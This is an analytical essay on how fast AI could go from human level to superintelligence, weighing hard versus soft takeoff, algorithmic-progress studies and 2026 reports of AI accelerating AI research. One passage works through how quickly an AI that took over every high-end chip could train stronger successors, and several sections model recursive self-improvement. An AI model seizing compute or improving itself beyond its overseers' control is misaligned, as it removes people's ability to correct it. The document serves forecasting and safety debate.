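Go is also an unusually easy world to learn. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell notes that AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's AI chips and played far more games than any person could in a lifetime. A small network can model everything that happens on a Go board, so most of a brain's capacity is wasted on the game. The real world is vastly more complicated, and larger networks keep learning more about it. A commenter objected that AI has also beaten the best humans at Dota 2, which is much more complicated than Go. But a program can still practice Dota 2 by playing against itself at high speed, which isn't possible for real-world work such as running a restaurant.

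Greenblatt also replied that even if the brain doesn't learn by copying text, engineers could combine a brain-like algorithm with a huge amount of imitation. That might make an early version useful while it was still too weak to work alone, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes answered by analogy that a module that made a person automatically repeat someone else's words would probably get in the way of that person's understanding. He added that a hybrid no better than an LLM would be irrelevant to his claim, which is about the step from AI that can do what LLMs can't to superintelligence.

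Greenblatt thought the question was whether developers could use human data at all, not whether they could insert imitation into the brain's own algorithm. That seems right, because people learn a great deal from what others write, and developers with trillions of words available would have a strong incentive to find a way to use them.

### Weaker versions first

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is the best-known critic of the idea that AI will suddenly leap ahead. He argues, in Byrnes's summary, that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would already have found it, because the profits would be enormous.

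Byrnes concedes that technologies with so much profit at stake rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he gives a few examples of ideas that came late, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He also mentions causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. The suitcase and the bat are weak evidence, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve either. Causal inference is a better example, because capable people were working on it and still missed something simple.

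Christiano's other argument would apply even if the algorithm is still undiscovered. People usually build a poor version of a technology before a good one. A machine's advantages over a brain, such as speed, size and easy copying, can make up for a weak algorithm before AI reaches human level. If an AI needed a hundred times as many attempts as a person to learn a job, but made them a thousand times faster, a company could already sell its services. Christiano therefore expects the economy to change dramatically before superintelligence arrives. In one formulation, world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

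Byrnes replied that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He couldn't see what that bottleneck would be. If researchers understood in outline how the brain figures things out, they could look up the missing details in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers, which are another kind of overhang, one of knowledge rather than chips.

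Greenblatt suggested that efficiency would be the bottleneck. The first version of the new algorithm might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, but a large company could still run it. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a far bigger cluster of chips to automate large parts of AI research. A simple core algorithm also wouldn't guarantee quick progress. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, but getting from the first LLMs to current ones still took years of research.

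Another commenter made a similar point about evolution, which works by small changes that each have to be useful or at least harmless when they appear. If the brain's algorithm has, say, twenty components, earlier brains must have worked without some of them. Engineers who found the first ten might get an AGI that was very expensive to run or no better than an unskilled worker, and they would still have to discover the rest. But engineers might not find the components in the order in which evolution added them. A third commenter compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Steam engines developed gradually from cruder machines, but the copy may not move until the last piece is in place.

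Byrnes accepted that brain-like AI would work badly before it worked well. He expected the bad versions to do nothing that LLMs couldn't already do, so few people would notice them. This becomes more plausible as LLMs improve, because a new method has to get further before anyone would use it. But better LLMs also weaken Byrnes's picture of a small team with a few chips surprising an unprepared world. He compared LLMs to pre-AlphaGo Go programs, which already played quite well. Greenblatt pointed out that on this analogy LLMs would automate much of human work first, and the new method would then beat the best humans over a year or two with vast computing resources.

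Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. He warned that the figure was unstable and that he might go slightly higher out of deference to people who disagree with him. This scenario is more extreme than Byrnes's forecast, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt thought a large jump in algorithms was more likely. He gave about a 10% chance that an advance worth at least two years of AI progress would arrive suddenly before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one would arrive before AI becomes vastly superhuman. Two years of progress was perhaps equivalent to 400 times as much computing power.

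Part of his evidence was the enormous investment in AI. A gradual takeoff predicts such investment, because early systems would be worth a lot of money. The basement scenario makes almost no prediction about it. Greenblatt reasonably thought the boom should shift the odds by about two to one against the basement scenario. The result still depends a lot on where people started. Someone who had thought the two scenarios equally likely should now give the basement about one chance in three, but someone who had been 90% sure of it should still be about 82% sure.

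### A new paradigm on the old trend

In the 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that the need for a new approach might hardly change the forecast of when AGI will arrive. He was responding to people who think LLMs can't become AGI and conclude that AGI must be far away. Alexander asks how different the new approach would have to be. The human brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely be one too. The sceptic Yann LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning, but not LLMs.

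Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb under which something that has lasted T years has a T ÷ (T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. The transformer appeared nine years before the essay, so the chance of going at least nine more years without an equally important advance is 9/18, or one half, and the chance of going at least three more is 9/12, or three quarters. The next such advance therefore has a 25% chance of arriving within three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years and an even chance within sixteen.

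This method is very rough because it uses one past interval and ignores what the new approach has to do. Still, it shows why "LLMs aren't enough" doesn't prove that AGI is generations away. Alexander thinks the wait is probably shorter than this estimate, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AIs are starting to help.

Alexander also argues that new paradigms have so far kept progress going when an older method could no longer turn scale into results. He expects that if LLMs stop improving, companies will spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, and one of them will continue from where LLMs stopped, at about the same rate. On this view, finding a missing algorithm would continue the existing trend rather than cause the sudden jump of a hard takeoff.

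But the essay also gives a reason to expect a break in the trend. Alexander says most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and the next paradigm could use the data centres that already exist. A method only slightly better than LLMs would continue the trend, but if it learned as efficiently as Byrnes expects, those data centres would give it millions of times more computing power than it needed to reach human level. So Alexander's conclusion depends on the new method being a modest improvement, which Byrnes denies.

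### How efficient the brain already is

Cannell disputes that a vastly better algorithm exists. A design is on the Pareto frontier if nobody can improve it in one respect without making it worse in another. A new field starts far from the frontier, so large gains are easy at first and then run out. For example, programmers long ago got everything they could out of the old Atari game consoles, and even the best programmer couldn't make one run a modern game engine.

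Cannell thinks the brain is already close to as energy-efficient as it can be without losing other capabilities. Yudkowsky had written that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the laws of thermodynamics allow. Cannell estimates that the brain performs about 10^14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts. A millionfold improvement would leave about one electronvolt for each operation, which is less than ordinary computing needs to work reliably. Exotic computers could in theory use less, but they would have to give up a lot in size, speed or reliability.

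The number of chips also limits how fast an AI could improve. In 2023 Cannell estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, which together could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations a day. Cannell expects training a human-level AI to take between 10^24 and 10^26 operations, and assumes that each higher level needs ten times more than the one below. At the high end, an AI that took over every chip would need about 12 days to train a successor one level higher. At the low end, it could climb two levels in under a day and a half. The stock of chips has grown greatly since then, so the same calculation would now give a faster climb. Cannell expected this, but also expected the rest of civilisation to become more capable and harder to overtake.

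Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 operations is 50 times below the low end of Cannell's range. The difference matters more for whether someone could train an AGI in a basement than for whether a small company could. One estimate in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* was that 3 × 10^23 operations cost about $200,000 in 2025. At that price, 10^24 would cost about $670,000 and 10^26 about $67 million. So even if Cannell is right about the hardware, a fairly small laboratory could afford to train the first AGI if it had the right algorithm.

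Cannell doubts that such an algorithm remains to be discovered. Brains have evolved for hundreds of millions of years, and separate lineages have arrived at similar designs. Researchers then rediscovered much the same design in neural networks, which approximate the ideal way to learn from evidence. A far better design would have to be very different from all of these and still run well on chips that engineers have adapted to current neural networks. Cannell also counts each year of smooth progress as evidence against a sudden leap.

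This is a stronger argument against Yudkowsky than against Byrnes. Yudkowsky expected AI to become far more efficient than the brain, while Byrnes only needs an algorithm about as efficient as the brain's and much more efficient than an LLM's. If the brain is close to the limit of possible efficiency and LLMs are far behind it, a new algorithm has a large gap to close. Cannell thinks the gap is small. GPT-4's training took roughly as much computation as Cannell attributes to a human brain over a lifetime, and it produced a system with some but not all human abilities. The size of the gap depends on how much the brain computes, and published guesses differ by factors of hundreds or more.

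### The Riemann hypothesis and other evidence from 2026

Byrnes also answered the claim that someone would already have found a better algorithm by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, which remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He wrote that billions of dollars of research might or might not have solved it. He added that the 

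proof could still be simple even though it was hard to find, since many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

The example was out of date in less than 18 months. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes Claude's failed attempt in August to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that an infinite set of special points, called zeros, all lie on one line. Claude did raise the proportion known to lie on it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than humans have ever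 written in the language. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after running it through several independent checkers.

This partly supports Byrnes. People can fail to solve a problem for 167 years, seem no closer in August and solve it in November, so a lack of visible progress on a brain-like algorithm is poor evidence that it is far away.

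The proof is a bad example of a simple idea that everyone had missed. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, and that one number theorist described the argument as drawing on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The length of the Lean code is weaker evidence of complexity than it might seem. Claude's Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, although the papers that completed the original proof came to about 130 pages, building on a lot of earlier mathematics. Mathematicians may eventually find a short explanation of the Riemann proof, but for now it looks more like Hanson's accumulation of many pieces than one missing insight.

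The result also counts against Byrnes's view of LLMs. In 2025 he expected them to remain a "mundane productivity enhancer", like programming tools and search engines, and doubted that they would become autonomous researchers. In mathematics, at least, they have gone well beyond that. This makes it more likely that LLMs will help to find the missing algorithm, if there is one. Byrnes had considered that possibility and said he wasn't sure it mattered, because his concern was what would happen afterwards. But it matters for the speed of takeoff, because the world would already have very capable AI when the algorithm was found.

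Byrnes defended his view of LLMs in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), which came out before the Riemann proof. Suppose solving a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time solves it about once in a hundred billion billion attempts. If reinforcement learning raises the figure to 95%, the model succeeds 36% of the time. It can now solve a problem it almost never solved before, even though it could already get each step right some of the time. Byrnes contrasted this with AlphaZero, which went beyond centuries of human chess and Go knowledge in training runs of up to 72 hours. He compared the new mathematics LLMs were producing at the time to learning a stranger's name, because experts could fit it into ideas they already had.

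That comparison is hard to apply to a proof that experts expect to spend years understanding. Byrnes could correctly reply that a human expert steered the work, and that Claude built on 200 years of human number theory instead of inventing its own. But human mathematicians also build on other people's work, and making known steps reliable enough to combine thousands of them has turned out to be far more useful than it sounds.

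His more specific claim is that LLMs can't keep learning over months and years as people do. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explained in January that developers freeze a model's internal numbers before release, so it learns nothing lasting from its conversations. Byrnes argued in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that imitation can't supply this ability. If developers wrote a program that kept retraining a model on its own experience, the learning would come from that program, not from anything the model had learned by imitation.

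Some people at Anthropic were more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, chief executive Dario Amodei said that continual learning might be easier than it seems, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Meanwhile, models can write notes to themselves and read them later. *Prosaic Continual Learning* expects this to become quite useful in 2026 and 2027, because newer models are better at finding what they need in long records and ignoring the rest. Older models can handle notes badly. Kimi K2.5, for example, kept bringing up an irrelevant note about an apple, while Claude ignored it.

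Notes may be enough for many jobs. An employee with a poor memory and excellent files can still run a project, and Claude kept the Fermat project going for 11 days. But a computer could check whether each of Claude's steps was correct, which isn't possible in most long projects. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes Byrnes's preferred comparison, to skilled immigrants, who start contributing to an economy immediately without anyone redesigning their workplaces. An AI running an ordinary business for a year without help would be much better evidence against his view than a proof of another theorem.

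LLMs also need far more examples than people do. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in twenty years, while a large model may train on 10 trillion, about 45,000 times as many. Reinforcement learning is even less efficient. In pretraining, the model can learn something from every word, but a long attempt at a problem in reinforcement learning may end in a single pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. Developers still use it because that bit is about an ability they want the model to have.

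The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people also learn from what they see and do, and start with what evolution put in their genes. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence that there is a way to learn from much less data. Byrnes's forecast also requires the algorithm to use very little computing power. The brain's ability to learn from little data doesn't establish that, because an algorithm could learn from as few words as a child does and still need a data centre to do it.

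## Whether a hard takeoff needs a single algorithm

Byrnes's forecast depends on a powerful algorithm that nobody has found. If no such algorithm exists, a hard takeoff could still come from many small improvements. One hundred improvements of 7.15% each, compounded, make an AI about 1,000 times better, as a single large insight might. The two paths differ in how much warning people get and how easily rivals keep up.

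If the hundred improvements arrive evenly over a year, the AI's ability doubles about every five weeks, and anyone who tracks its performance will notice within a few months. A single insight would come without such warning. But small steps give people time to respond only if they also come slowly. If the hundred improvements arrived within a week, the AI's ability would double every 17 hours, and a government could do little more about that than about a single jump.

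A rival who learns the one big insight catches up completely, while a rival who learns 50 of the 100 small improvements is still behind by a factor of about 32. A lead built from many small improvements is therefore safer, unless someone steals all of the leader's code. However, separate teams often find the same small improvements independently, which would keep them closer together, as Hanson expected.

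### How fast software could improve itself

In his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky restated the dispute with Hanson as a question about returns, meaning how much more ability an AI gets each time it puts its gains back into improving itself. He had no number for this. He suggested that people on each side write down the curve they believed in, so that others could check it against history.

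A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let S be the level of an AI's software, measured by how little computation it needs. At S = 2, it does the same work with half the computation it needed at S = 1. Let R be cumulative research, meaning all the research that has gone into the software so far. Then suppose that

S = R^r

The exponent r is the number of times the software's quality doubles when cumulative research doubles. Doubling the research makes the software four times as good if r is 2, and 41% better if r is 0.5.

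Now suppose AIs do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. In the model, R grows at a rate of S.

Doubling S requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the AIs do that research twice as fast, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

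If the first doubling takes six months, the model gives these results:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.5 | twice as long | 512 years |

With r = 2, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.2, then 3, then 2.1, and the infinite series finishes in about 20.5 months, though real software would reach some limit first. The first five doublings take almost 17 months, and the next five take three. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 0.5, the software gains the same amount every year, which soon becomes a very small percentage of its current level.

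None of these cases involves a large insight. Thousands of tiny improvements could produce the same curve, as long as research keeps yielding them at the right rate. Researchers call the accelerating case a software intelligence explosion because AI-made software improvements drive it while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Whether an r above 1 produces a hard takeoff depends on how long the first doubling takes. With r = 2 and a first doubling of one month, the series finishes in three and a half months, which most people would call a hard takeoff. If the first doubling takes two years instead, the series takes almost seven years.

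It is also unclear how far a given gain in efficiency would take an AI beyond human ability. Greenblatt estimated that AIs at the level of top humans gain about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability from each tenfold increase in computation. If gains in software efficiency have the same effect, ten doublings add about 3.6 standard deviations. Greenblatt's benchmark for going from skilled to strongly superhuman was 5.5 standard deviations, which would take about fifteen doublings. The extra five doublings take two and a half years at r = 1, but just over two weeks at r = 2. So when returns are high, the exact threshold for superintelligence has little effect on when an AI reaches it.

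Nobody knows r well. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last, and self-improvement fizzles out. At 3.6, the whole series of doublings finishes in about 15 months. At 1.2, progress speeds up, but ten doublings still take a little over three years, which is a soft takeoff.

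Estimates of r compare past improvements in software with the amount of research that went into them, so they depend on measuring those improvements accurately. If some of the progress credited to research came from bigger computers, r is lower than estimated.

### When research needs experiments

In the model, research consists only of thinking. But AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training AI systems, which takes computing power, and the amount of computing power is fixed by definition in a software intelligence explosion.

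Suppose each step of research takes a week of thinking and then a week of computation. AIs that think instantly would make research only twice as fast. In a milder case, extra thinking always helps, but less than proportionately. If doubling S makes research only 41% faster, then with r = 2 every doubling takes the same six months, and growth is steadily exponential rather than explosive. More generally, if research speeds up in proportion to S^a, progress accelerates only when r × a is greater than 1.

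One reply is that AIs with better judgment could choose more informative experiments. They could also test ideas on small models and train a large one only to confirm the best. Another reply is that better software reduces the computation each experiment needs, so if a training run needs half as much, the same chips can do two.

Each reply has limits. Better judgment can't save much more once nearly every experiment is well chosen. Testing on small models is useful only if what works on them also works on large ones. And if the important experiments are always the largest possible ones, researchers will use better software to run more ambitious experiments rather than more of them.

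Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the feedback loop into parts that different evidence can test. Better models do more research work. This work adds to total research effort, by an amount that depends on how much research needs computing power. The total effort then produces better models. Weakness in any part can stop progress from accelerating. For example, an AI might do the work of a million researchers and still improve slowly if all that work has to wait for the same chips.

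### Where past gains came from

The history of language models is a partial test of whether software improves in small steps or large ones. Researchers measure an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better training method cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 10^20 operations to reach a certain score and the new one takes 10^19, the gain is 10.

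Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That is a doubling every eight months, which looks like the result of a long series of discoveries. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find which discoveries were responsible.

They began with ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it contributes. They took a small modern transformer, undid individual improvements, such as newer ways of keeping track of word order or of adjusting the network during training, and measured how much more computation the network then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two.

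The improvements also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern transformer with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separately measured gains gave a predicted efficiency gain of 21.7 times, but the measured gain was 7.9 times.

Measured in doublings, the combined gain was about two thirds of what it would have been if the separate gains had multiplied. If the hundred improvements of 7.15% overlapped to the same degree, they would make an AI about 100 times better instead of 1,000.

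Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other work for three improvements they hadn't tested: better training data, better ways of dividing text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each piece. The total was still only about 76, 290 times less than the 22,000 they were trying to explain.

To look for the rest, they trained networks of different sizes, with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending these trends gives the transformer an advantage of about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017, when it appeared, and 352-fold at those of 2023. Removing the smaller improvements made since 2017 set the transformer back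 by nearly the same factor at every size.

A correction to how developers divide computing power between network size and training text also became more valuable with scale. An influential 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in computing power into a larger network. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that size and text should grow equally, so a developer with 100 times as much computing power should train a network ten times as large on ten times as much text. The two methods perform about equally well at the scales Kaplan's group tested, but their results diverge at larger scales. At 2023 budgets, the correction was worth a factor of 3.7.

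Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a total gain of about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 11.7 doublings. Because gains multiply, their shares are easiest to compare in doublings. The transformer accounts for 8.5 doublings and the Chinchilla correction for 1.9, together 88% of the total. Everything else accounts for only 1.4.

These figures are uncertain. The experiments used tiny networks, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the measured trends across a huge range, and small errors in the LSTM's trend would change them a lot. Researchers also spent years learning how to train large transformers well, and LSTMs might have scaled better with the same effort. The 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000 could come from better data or from many small improvements that the study missed.

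The study also stops in 2023 and covers only pretraining, so it leaves out reinforcement learning, which has since contributed a great deal to what LLMs can do. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to models that reason at length before answering helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation. The finding that two changes dominated may therefore not hold for AI progress as a whole.

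### Large insights that need large computers

On the narrower question of pretraining, the result favours Yudkowsky's view that progress comes from a few powerful insights over Hanson's view that it comes from many small ones. Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future progress may also depend on new architectures.

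But even the transformer was a modest jump compared with what a hard takeoff from one algorithm requires. Developers of notable models were multiplying their computing budgets by about 4.1 each year, so a 77-fold gain equals about three years of that growth. The insight in Byrnes's scenario would have to take AI from unimpressive to superintelligent with very little further work.

An insight that arrives late can cause a bigger jump. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, developers could have used it immediately on that year's computers and gained a factor of 352 instead of 77, worth more than four years of growth in computing power. This is a version of the overhang argument.

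Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes the same point but explains why such a delay would be unlikely to last. Overhangs of this kind tend to shrink because more computing power makes an insight easier to find as well as more valuable. By 2026, even a badly built transformer would have beaten an LSTM by a margin too wide to miss.

The dependence on scale counts against a takeoff on very little hardware. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the decade's better algorithms made training with only 10^16 operations about 20 times more efficient. Hardware improved more, by a factor of about 32 if it followed Moore's law. Someone limited to small experiments would also have had trouble finding the Chinchilla correction, because it made almost no difference at small scales.

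This is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky's 2008 guess about a mind on a desktop computer than to Byrnes's forecast. Byrnes's brain-like AGI would take about 2 × 10^22 operations to train, slightly more than the 2023 budgets that Gundlach and colleagues used for their estimate of 352. A small company could therefore benefit from an insight that works only at that scale, but it would still need enough computing power for the failed attempts before the successful one.

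Past progress may be a poor guide to a software intelligence explosion. If the stock of chips is fixed, the largest possible training run stops growing, and so do the gains from running an old idea at a larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who discovers nothing new but trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with more computing power. The model's efficiency appears to rise by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer.

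Anyone who estimates r from the first measurement credits researchers with progress that came from buying chips. Forethought roughly estimated the size of this error, using figures from an earlier version of the study. With training runs held at 10^18 operations, pretraining efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7 or 8. Most of that slower progress came from the switch to the transformer.

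That is a reason to expect slower progress once the number of chips stops growing, but Forethought also gives a reason to expect faster progress. Each increase in computing power may make a new set of algorithms useful. If developers first build enough chips for training runs of 10^32 operations, a software intelligence explosion that starts then could draw on many ideas that don't work at today's scale. Past progress at smaller scales is a poor guide to how many such ideas there are. This makes the odds of an explosion more uncertain, but it isn't much evidence for one.

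Forethought suspects that the dependence on scale is even stronger than Gundlach and colleagues found. Gundlach's team treated mixture-of-experts designs as a constant gain of 2, but later studies estimated gains of 7 and 20 that keep growing with computing power. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no rewards to learn from.

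If this is right, a legal limit on the size of training runs would hold back AI for longer than people have assumed, because better algorithms would weaken its effect more slowly. Letting training runs grow while restricting research into algorithms would work less well, since each increase in scale would make the next algorithmic improvement easier to find.

### Byrnes's reading of the same history

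Byrnes bases a conclusion about takeoff on an estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that changes to the core learning algorithm, other than the transformer and its correct tuning, have made training at most about ten times more efficient since 2018, or roughly 30% a year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress multiplied efficiency by about 4 each year, which would come to more than 16,000 times over seven years.

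Byrnes suspects that much of the difference is double counting. Suppose a company's chips use 60% of their capacity for useful work. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a problem, and the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then find a way to raise it back to 60%. They could reasonably call this a 1.5-fold improvement in software, but from the outside the company has only bought more chips. Such improvements are also limited, since a chip can't use more than 100% of its capacity.

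A small model called nanochat provides a check on this account. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks but cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could be the product of factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 2.5 from engineering for particular chips and 5 from better learning algorithms. Byrnes has never trained an LLM, and these factors are guesses. A different split would fit the total just as well.

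Byrnes thinks researchers get close to the best an approach can do fairly quickly, so a new kind of AI might soon go from working at all to working extremely well. Greenblatt had argued that a simple core algorithm wouldn't guarantee quick progress, because people would still need years to make it efficient. If that were generally true, the LLM era should have produced a long series of refinements that together cut training costs by orders of magnitude, but Byrnes thinks it didn't.

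Byrnes doesn't consider this strong evidence, and there is good reason for caution, because his figure of ten leaves out the years people spent collecting better data and learning how to use reinforcement learning. He replies that brain-like AGI wouldn't depend on training data and would be cheap enough to allow much faster experiments. That may be true of the AI he has in mind, but he assumes the efficiency that his critics dispute.

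On Byrnes's reading, the evidence that makes a jump from a single algorithm more plausible also makes a takeoff through small improvements less plausible. If human researchers quickly use up the improvements available within one approach, AIs doing research on LLMs will use them up even sooner. A software intelligence explosion would then stall unless the AIs found a new approach. Someone who expects many large gains from small refinements has reason to think the jump less plausible and the takeoff through small improvements more plausible.

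### AI's contribution to AI research in 2026

Until recently, arguments about self-improvement had to rely on comparisons with evolution, economies or nuclear reactors. In late 2026, direct evidence was available from companies where AI does part of the research.

The most detailed study came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and they were confident that faster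 growth in training computation did not cause it.

The main public measurement is an index that combines scores from many tests. Anthropic's scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do.

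Outsiders can't check the whole case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about that evidence, although METR had an incentive to protect its reputation and took no payment from Anthropic.

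The estimate surprised some close observers of the subject. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

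If progress doubles in speed and stays at that rate, ten years of progress will take five, which is not a takeoff. Some of the acceleration must also be temporary, because it comes from AIs taking over work that people used to do. Once AIs do all of that work, further acceleration requires high enough returns to research. Davidson therefore treats the study as strong evidence that AIs will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

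Davidson's views changed most on how much research work better models can do. A moderate improvement in the models had greatly increased the amount of useful work they did. Davidson was less sure about computing power. Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed without faster growth in computing power, which counts against economists who believed that chips would immediately limit progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

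However, computing power was still growing during this period, even if no faster than before. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue without that growth, and Davidson thinks a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow it later. The doubling doesn't settle the matter, because in the example of a week of thinking followed by a week of computation, research doubles in speed and then can't go any faster.

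Another possible limit is judgment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, but these mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original measurements, the length of the tasks models could complete, measured by how long they take human testers, doubled every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work requiring judgment than at coding.

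In one test of judgment, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is closer to these tasks than to writing code. If AIs did 80% of a research project instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the project would go five times as fast, and better coding could not speed it up further.

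Google DeepMind's experience shows that automating a lot of work needn't speed up the whole process. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI was taking over some parts. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code by then. But about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

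In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) describes a Financial Times interview in which he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains and its release of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Kavukcuoglu was using "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors, and did not claim that the process ran by itself. AI can be a major factor in this sense without speeding up progress overall, for instance if its help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding each new gain. More frequent releases also don't mean that models are improving faster. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it addresses the whole process directly, but it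 might not apply to Google in the weeks that followed.

The difference between the two companies is harder to explain. Anthropic may have got more out of AI, or METR may have measured progress differently. Some of Anthropic's gain may also be specific to the tests in its index. If the difference is real, it affects competition between companies as well as the speed of progress. A company could pull ahead of a rival with similar methods by automating research sooner, without having a secret algorithm.

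Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, even if returns are too low for progress to keep accelerating. At that pace, ten years of progress would take about three to five years. This would still be a soft takeoff, though Davidson doubts that society could cope with it.

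## What whole brain emulation requires

Whole brain emulation would copy an existing general intelligence by scanning a brain and running its structure as software. The takeoffs described so far all begin instead with a person or an AI working out how to build one. The best-known plan for emulation is the roadmap in *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which came out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford.

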